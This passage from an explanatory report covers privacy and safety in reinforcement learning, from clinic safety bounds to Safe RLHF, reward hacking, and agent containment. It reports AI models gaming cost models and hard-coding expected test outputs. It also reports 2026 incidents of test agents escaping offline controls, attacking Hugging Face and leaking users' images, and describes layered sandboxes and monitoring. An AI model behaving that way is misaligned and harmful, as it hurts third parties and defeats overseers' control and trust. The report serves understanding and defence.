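More data would help private reinforcement learning. Language models with strong privacy guarantees were trained on data from a million to a billion users, while the existing benchmark for the swing-up task had 40 episodes. Few clinics could supply even 30,000 courses of treatment.

A value of ε is also hard to interpret unless the reader knows how much data it covers. *PrivORL* (2025), which generates artificial datasets for training policies, distinguishes between protecting a single step and protecting a whole episode. If the app protected each day at ε = 1, the combined ε for a 60-day course would be 60.

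### Certifying safety from noisy data

Privacy can also make a safe policy look unsafe. Suppose 80 of the 1,000 patients who tried a new policy were harmed. Before offering the policy to everyone, the clinic wants to be 95% confident that the true harm rate is below its limit of 10%.

With the raw data, the one-sided 95% upper bound is

0.08 + 1.645·√(0.08 × 0.92 / 1,000) = 0.094,

or 9.4%, so the policy passes. Under joint privacy, other patients will notice whether the clinic releases the policy, so the decision has to rest on a noisy count. At ε = 1, the noise understates the count by more than 2.3 patients only 5% of the time. Adding 2.3 patients as a margin raises the bound to about 9.6%, and the policy still passes.

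Under local privacy, each phone can use *randomised response*. At ε = 1, there is a 73% chance that the phone reports truthfully whether the patient was harmed; otherwise, it reports the opposite. About 306 phones will report harm, though only 80 patients were harmed. The clinic can correct for the false reports on average, which brings the estimate back to 8%, but the standard error rises from 0.9 to 3.2 percentage points. The upper bound is now 13.2%, so the policy fails.

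| At ε = 1 | 95% upper bound with 1,000 patients | Patients needed to get below 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Raw data | 9.4% | 500 |
| Noise added once to the total | 9.6% | 700 |
| Randomised response on each phone | 13.2% | 6,700 |

*The last column assumes that the estimated rate is again exactly 8%.*

The clinic could also relax privacy. At ε = 3, randomised response gives a bound of 9.9% with the original 1,000 patients, but an observer who started at 50% could then be 95% sure whether a given patient was harmed.

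The difference matters immediately for a learner that must obey the limit from the first patient. Under S-OPS's mixing rule, the share of patients who stay on the baseline depends on the highest plausible risk of the new policy. If the baseline harms 5% of patients, a bound of 9.4% or 9.6% lets the clinic use the new policy for everyone. A bound of 13.2% requires the clinic to keep 39% of patients on the baseline, even though the policy and its true risk are the same.

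Central noise has a small effect only if the clinic reviews the total infrequently. If it reviews the total after every patient, it needs the running count with block subtotals, and at ε = 1 the typical noise after 1,000 patients is about 38. This raises the upper bound to about 14%, which is worse than with randomised response. If it reviews the total after every 100 patients, it can add noise once to each group's count and sum the groups, and the bound stays near 9.6%. A clinic that wants to stop a harmful policy quickly therefore has to accept either weaker privacy or noisier warnings.

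Evaluating a policy from old records is harder still. *Differentially Private Policy Evaluation* (2016) introduced the first private algorithms for estimating the value of a fixed policy. Under importance weighting, a patient with a weight of 9 counts as nine patients, so the noise must be nine times as large to hide that patient. With three decisions, weights can reach 729, and the margin for noise alone would be about 1,700 harmed patients in a study of 1,000. Capping the weights reduces the noise but also lowers the estimated number of harms. To stay on the safe side, the clinic would have to estimate the number of unharmed patients and subtract it from the total.

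Privacy does not weaken every safeguard. A rule that blocks exercise prompts while blood sugar is low can run on the patient's phone using the true reading, and under either form of privacy the phone does not have to report that it blocked a prompt. Privacy makes safety harder to achieve when the safeguard has to learn from other people's data.

### Rare harms

Suppose the harm is a hospital admission, the limit is one in 1,000 patients, and the policy's observed rate is one in 2,000. With raw data, the clinic needs about 12,000 patients, with six admissions among them, to certify the policy. It needs about 20,000 with central noise at ε = 1 and the same margin of 2.3 patients, and about ten million with randomised response.

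Central noise matters more here than before, because a margin of 2.3 is large next to a count of six, but the noise stays the same size as the study grows. Randomised response gets its noise from the patients who were not harmed, so its noise grows with the study. Among ten million patients, about 2.7 million would falsely report an admission, compared with only 5,000 who had one.

Local privacy also prevents the clinic from investigating, because its doctors can't tell which reports are true. They can't learn whether all six patients had the same heart condition. Under joint privacy, the clinic holds the true records, so its doctors can phone the patients and find out what happened.

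The clinic could exempt reports of serious harm from the noise. Patients would agree at enrolment to report hospital admissions openly, while their phones would still randomise data about their daily activity. Those who object could decline to join. This gives up privacy for the facts that some patients most want to hide, but six identified admissions are more useful to the next patient than ten million randomised answers. I think the exemption is justified where a policy can cause serious harm.

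### Guaranteeing privacy and safety together

None of the private learners described here limits harm while it learns, and the constrained learners described earlier do not guarantee privacy. *Guaranteed Feasibility in Differentially Private Linearly Constrained Convex Optimization* (2024) and *Differentially Private Linear Programming* (2025) combine the two guarantees, but for a different problem. Both describe ways to calculate policies for constrained Markov decision processes while hiding the constraints, such as which states are hazardous and how much hazard the designer tolerates. The resulting policy is still guaranteed to obey the true constraints.

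Noise can help hide a limit without letting the policy exceed it, if the noise can only make the limit stricter. If the true limit is 20 prompts, for example, a designer could draw a random limit between 16 and 20 and plan for that one. Somebody who studied the policy would then learn little about the exact limit. The policy would lose some reward, since it would usually send fewer prompts than it could.

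The clinic has a harder problem because it has to learn how its patients respond from the same records it wants to protect. A natural approach is to give a constrained learner such as DOPE noisy counts and make its cost estimates more pessimistic by the margin E. The noisy counts would protect privacy, and safety would hold with high probability if the allowance for error included the small chance that the noise exceeds the margin.

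The app again has too little data. After 1,000 patients, even the noise a trusted operator adds to the app's counts is typically more than ten times the average count. The learner could not confirm that any new policy stays within the limit, so it would keep all 1,000 patients on the baseline.

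## Constraints when reinforcement learning trains language models

Developers who train language models rarely face the shortage of data found in clinics. A language model writes text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it can produce a million practice answers without involving patients. A practice answer that recommends a dangerous dose of a drug does no harm if nobody reads it.

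For a language model, the state is the question plus the text written so far, the action is the next token, and an episode is one complete answer. To reset, the training program returns to the question. Developers know the exact effect of every action, because adding a given token to a given text always produces the same longer text. Only the reward is uncertain. These conditions are close to those of a game, which largely explains why language models have become the biggest use of reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (Lan, 2026) lists InstructGPT, GPT-4 and Gemma as early examples of this use.

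Algorithms that count visits to each state are no use for language models, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10²⁵⁰⁰ possible answers of 500 tokens. Reinforcement learning still works because the model has already learned from existing text to write plausible sentences, so training only has to shift probability among answers that mostly make sense.

Developers also usually freeze the model before release. Behdin and colleagues note that most providers release new models every few months, but Cursor Tab is an exception that learns from live users. Constraints on the learning process therefore hardly matter for a model that only writes text during training, and developers can focus on how the finished model behaves and what it reveals about people.

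### Preferences and checkable answers

Nobody can write a formula for a good answer, so developers ask people to compare two answers to the same question. They then train a second network, the *reward model*, to give each answer a score r that predicts these choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the reward model predicts that 73% of raters will prefer A. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and PPO or a similar method makes high-scoring answers more likely. This is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF).

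A comparison of two answers shows which is better but not whether either is acceptable. Lan gives an example of two good answers that score 0.95 and 0.91. A method that trains directly on the comparison, without a reward model, treats the second answer only as the worse one and may make it less likely, although it is nearly as good. Lan uses the scores to reduce this effect. The lack of information about acceptability matters more when both answers are dangerous, because the less dangerous one is still marked as better.

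For mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the result. The reward is 1 if the answer is correct or the program passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. In a common method, the model attempts each problem several times, and each attempt is compared with the group's average. If two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so training reinforces the successes with a weight of 0.75 and discourages the failures with a weight of 0.25. If all eight fail, the model learns nothing from that problem. When each attempt has a one in 1,000 chance of success, all eight fail more than 99% of the time, so developers need problems that the model can already solve sometimes.

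### Staying near the starting model

In RLHF, developers normally subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model π₀:

maximise E[r] − β·D(π, π₀).

D is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, the average of ln(π/π₀) over the answers that the new model gives. It is zero if the probabilities haven't changed. The starting model thus resembles the baseline policy in conservative exploration, but the penalty sets no minimum level of performance, and D does not measure whether a change is an improvement.

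If 5% of the starting model's answers are harmful, removing all of them while keeping the relative frequencies of the other answers unchanged gives a KL divergence D of −ln 0.95, or about 0.05. Raising the harmful share to 13% also gives a D of about 0.05, so the penalty is about the same.

A small D limits how much worse the model can get, because the probability of any kind of answer can rise by at most √(D/2). But D adds up over the length of an answer. At 0.01 per token, a 500-token answer has a D of 5. √(D/2) is then above 1, so the formula allows any increase.

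The reward model is most reliable on text similar to what the raters saw, so the penalty discourages the language model from producing very different text.

### A separate score for harm

Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, asks raters to judge helpfulness and harm separately. One network learns a reward r for helpfulness and another learns a cost c for harm. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) gives the resulting problem as

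maximise E[r] subject to E[c] ≤ d,

where d is the limit that the developer chooses. This is a CMDP in which each answer counts as a single step. Safe RLHF solves it with the Lagrangian method, adjusting the weight λ on cost while PPO trains the model, and keeps the penalty for straying from the starting model.

An invented example shows what λ does. A user asks how to lose ten kilograms by next month, and the model has three possible answers.

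| Answer | Helpfulness r | Harm c | r − λc at λ = 0.1 | At λ = 0.5 | At λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A crash diet in detail | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 2.0 | −1.0 |
| A slower plan, with the reasons | 2.4 | −0.5 | 2.45 | 2.65 | 3.4 |
| A refusal | 0.2 | −2.0 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 4.2 |

A low value of λ, the weight on harm, favours harmful advice such as a crash diet, while a high value favours refusing questions that have safe and useful answers. Dai and colleagues adjusted λ automatically during training. Over three rounds, they cut the share of harmful answers on their test questions from 53% to under 3%.

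The limit still applies only to an average, and in Safe RLHF the cost of an answer can be negative, so harmless answers can offset harmful ones, just as safe patients offset unsafe ones in a signed sum. If 90 answers each have a cost of −1 and ten each have a cost of 9, the average is zero, so a model that gives very harmful answers a tenth of the time would meet a limit of zero. Counting each answer as 0 if harmless and 1 if harmful would prevent this, but it would treat a rude remark and a recipe for poison alike.

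Several later methods keep the two scores but change how they use them. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests a more general algorithm on the same problem. The algorithm also uses a moving weight, which it adjusts each round after estimating the average cost from several answers to each prompt.

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model unchanged. The model writes N candidate answers, and the system returns the one with the highest r − λc, the reward minus the weighted cost. In tests with Llama and Qwen models on BeaverTails, a public set of safety questions, every λ below the calibrated value broke the cost limit, while every λ above it met the limit but gave up helpfulness unnecessarily. This method is easier to reverse than retraining because a developer who changes the limit only has to recalculate λ.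 However, the model must generate N answers for each one a user sees.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* replaces the moving weight with a fixed penalty. That sounds like the "scalarization fallacy", but a fixed penalty can work if it applies only to the amount by which the average exceeds the limit. In the clinic's choice between treatments A and B, the score would be

0.6 + 0.4p − λ·max{0, 0.25p − 0.05},

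where p is the share of patients who receive A. For any λ above 1.6, the highest score is at p = 0.2, exactly the mixture that the clinic wanted. An ordinary penalty with the same λ would have given everyone B. The developer still has to choose a large enough λ, but overshooting no longer makes the policy too cautious, at least in theory. With a sampled estimate of the average, a very large λ would make training swing sharply whenever the estimate crossed the limit.

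### When the cost model is wrong

All these methods limit the score that a network assigns to harm, and the network makes mistakes. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning*, for example, takes its cost from a public model trained on human judgements of safety. If the language model learns to give harmful answers that the cost model scores as harmless, the average cost can fall while actual harm rises.

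Suppose 10% of a model's answers to a question are harmful, and the cost model flags 90% of those. Then 1% of all answers are harmful but look safe. If these also look the most helpful, as detailed instructions for something dangerous might, a system that picks the best-scoring of N answers will return one whenever the N answers include one.

With N = 1, the system returns a harmful answer 10% of the time. The rate falls to 2.8% with N = 2, because the cost model screens out most of the harmful answers, but rises again to 9.6% with N = 10. With N = 100, 63% of the returned answers are harmful, although the cost model rates nearly all of them as safe. PPO can have the same effect, since it also favours high-scoring answers and tries far more than 100 answers.

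OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) defines *reward hacking* as finding ways to get high rewards in training without achieving the intended outcome. The company says it is improving its reward models to catch unsafe behaviour across more tasks. Developers can also ask people to judge new answers from the current model, then retrain the cost model on the answers it misjudged. The penalty for diverging from the starting model also helps by slowing the search for such mistakes.

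Automatic checks are harder to fool than a learned score, but they cover only what somebody specified. A program can pass every test because the model wrote the expected outputs into it. Even when a program passes without hard-coded outputs, the tests don't show what else the model did while writing it, such as deleting another program's files.

### What ratings and conversations reveal

Preference data can be sensitive because a rater's choices may reveal opinions on politics or religion, and the conversations may contain anything a user typed. The audit described earlier could usually identify which of two prompts a model had been trained on.

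How likely a language model is to memorise training data depends partly on the stage at which the data are used. Pappu and colleagues found in 2024 that code-completion models were less likely to memorise examples used for the reward model or for reinforcement learning than examples used for direct fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce the text itself. One likely reason is that a rated conversation influences the final model only through a score. However, most examples memorised during earlier fine-tuning remained memorised after RLHF.

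The simplest way to protect raters is to randomly flip some of their choices before recording them. Suppose 80% of raters prefer answer A. At ε = 1, this method, called randomised response, records each true choice 73% of the time, so A wins only about 64% of the recorded comparisons. The developer can correct for the noise, but needs almost seven times as many comparisons to estimate the 80% as precisely as without it. At ε = 3, the developer needs only about a third more comparisons than without noise. As with repeat visits to the clinic, the privacy loss adds up if one rater makes many comparisons.

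Randomising the choices leaves the conversations unprotected. A developer can protect both by training the reward model with DP-SGD, which limits each record's influence and adds noise. The language model can then train against that reward model on public questions with no further loss of privacy. If the questions come from users, this second stage also needs noise.

In 2023, Wu, Inan and colleagues added noise at every stage of training versions of GPT-2 to write positive film reviews and to summarise forum posts. They reported quality competitive with ordinary training. The result is encouraging but provides little evidence of how much quality a modern assistant would lose, because GPT-2 is tiny by current standards and both tasks are simple.

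Differential privacy also doesn't protect secrets that the user has just given the model. An assistant may need to share a user's symptoms to book a medical appointment, but it should not send them to a restaurant. Lan used reinforcement learning to teach models this distinction, with 729 synthetic examples that each listed which details were appropriate to share and which were not. The trained models made substantially fewer inappropriate disclosures on similar examples and on PrivacyLens, a human-annotated benchmark, and remained about as useful.

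Synthetic examples keep real people's secrets out of the training data. Lan's method puts privacy into the reward, which makes disclosure rarer but doesn't guarantee a maximum rate. The reward also has to count usefulness, because otherwise a model that shares nothing would get a perfect score.

### Training with tools

Practice answers can harm people once developers connect a model to tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code. Such a system is called an *agent*. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares how chatbots and agents may respond when an attacker hides instructions in a document they read. A chatbot may produce misleading text, while an agent may run unauthorised code or send private data to the attacker.

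Tools also limit what a reset can undo. A developer can wipe the computer on which an agent practised, but can't undo a request that the agent has sent to another company's server. An agent with live internet access explores on real systems whose owners never agreed to take part. The condition on the learning process, which developers could ignore in text-only training, therefore applies again.

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks got past the controls meant to keep them offline and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) reports that thousands of agents left their test environment and that hundreds took part in the attack. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also required stronger isolation for jobs that run model-written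 code. In August, its largest planned training run was still on hold.

On September 20, a research model again gained limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until October 1, while it investigated and added two independent barriers. Kahn concludes that the measures announced in August were insufficient. They did leave a gap, but it is less clear whether they made escapes rarer. OpenAI had acknowledged dozens of earlier incidents and only this one since, though outside researchers suspected another from the same weekend. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that by late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

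These pauses are unusually direct evidence that safety can hold back reinforcement learning. Researchers can only assert in their papers' introductions that operators are reluctant, but here OpenAI stopped for about 25 days in under three months despite strong commercial reasons to continue. It writes of "great cost and delays to frontier research".

Some of the incidents also breached privacy. Kahn reports that agents leaked private images from ChatGPT users to the internet. Adding noise to the training algorithm does not stop an agent that can open the images and upload them. The developer has to block the agent's access to such files or to the internet.

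### Keeping training offline

OpenAI decided to cut off internet access during frontier model training. Campbell (2026), in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, reported the new rule on October 23, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* explained it in November. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, describes three nested barriers. A sandbox limits what the model's programs may do, a virtual machine separates them from the underlying computer, and a network boundary cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. OpenAI also monitors its frontier models throughout research.

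Like a safety filter, this kind of containment works however badly the model behaves and doesn't depend on a learned cost function. But its barriers are software, and a model that trains on difficult programming tasks gets better at finding flaws in software. A heating controller, by contrast, is unlikely to stumble on a way around a relief valve.

Multiple barriers help most if they fail independently. Three barriers that each fail in one run out of 1,000 would all fail together in one run out of a billion if their failures were independent, but in one run out of 1,000 if they all relied on the same faulty service. OpenAI therefore removed shared services that might be vulnerable and designed the new controls so that no single breach should be enough to reach the internet.

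The company tests the barriers by having teams of its strongest models try to break through them. These tests can find gaps, but even a clean result leaves considerable risk when thousands of agents run. If 10,000 test runs produce no escape, the 95% upper bound on the chance of one is about 0.03% per run. OpenAI used 10,000 agents together on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics, and at that upper bound a project of this size would average three escapes. The bound also assumes that later models are no better at escaping than those tested.

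A fast shutdown limits the damage when a barrier fails. In September, OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the job. A central system can now stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, not counting the time people need to decide to give one.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a *safety case*, an evidence-based argument of the kind that other safety-critical industries use. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and concedes that it is hard to be as rigorous about AI as about aviation or nuclear power. The proposal applies the safety test to the training process instead of the finished policy.

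Training offline also brings back the gap between simulation and reality. An agent that learns to search the web from stored pages does not encounter sites that change or react to it until after training. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI's employees then use the model while it has access to the live internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code, which the company describes as a major change in risk. The model must pass a safety review first, but afterward its safety depends much more on what it has learned.
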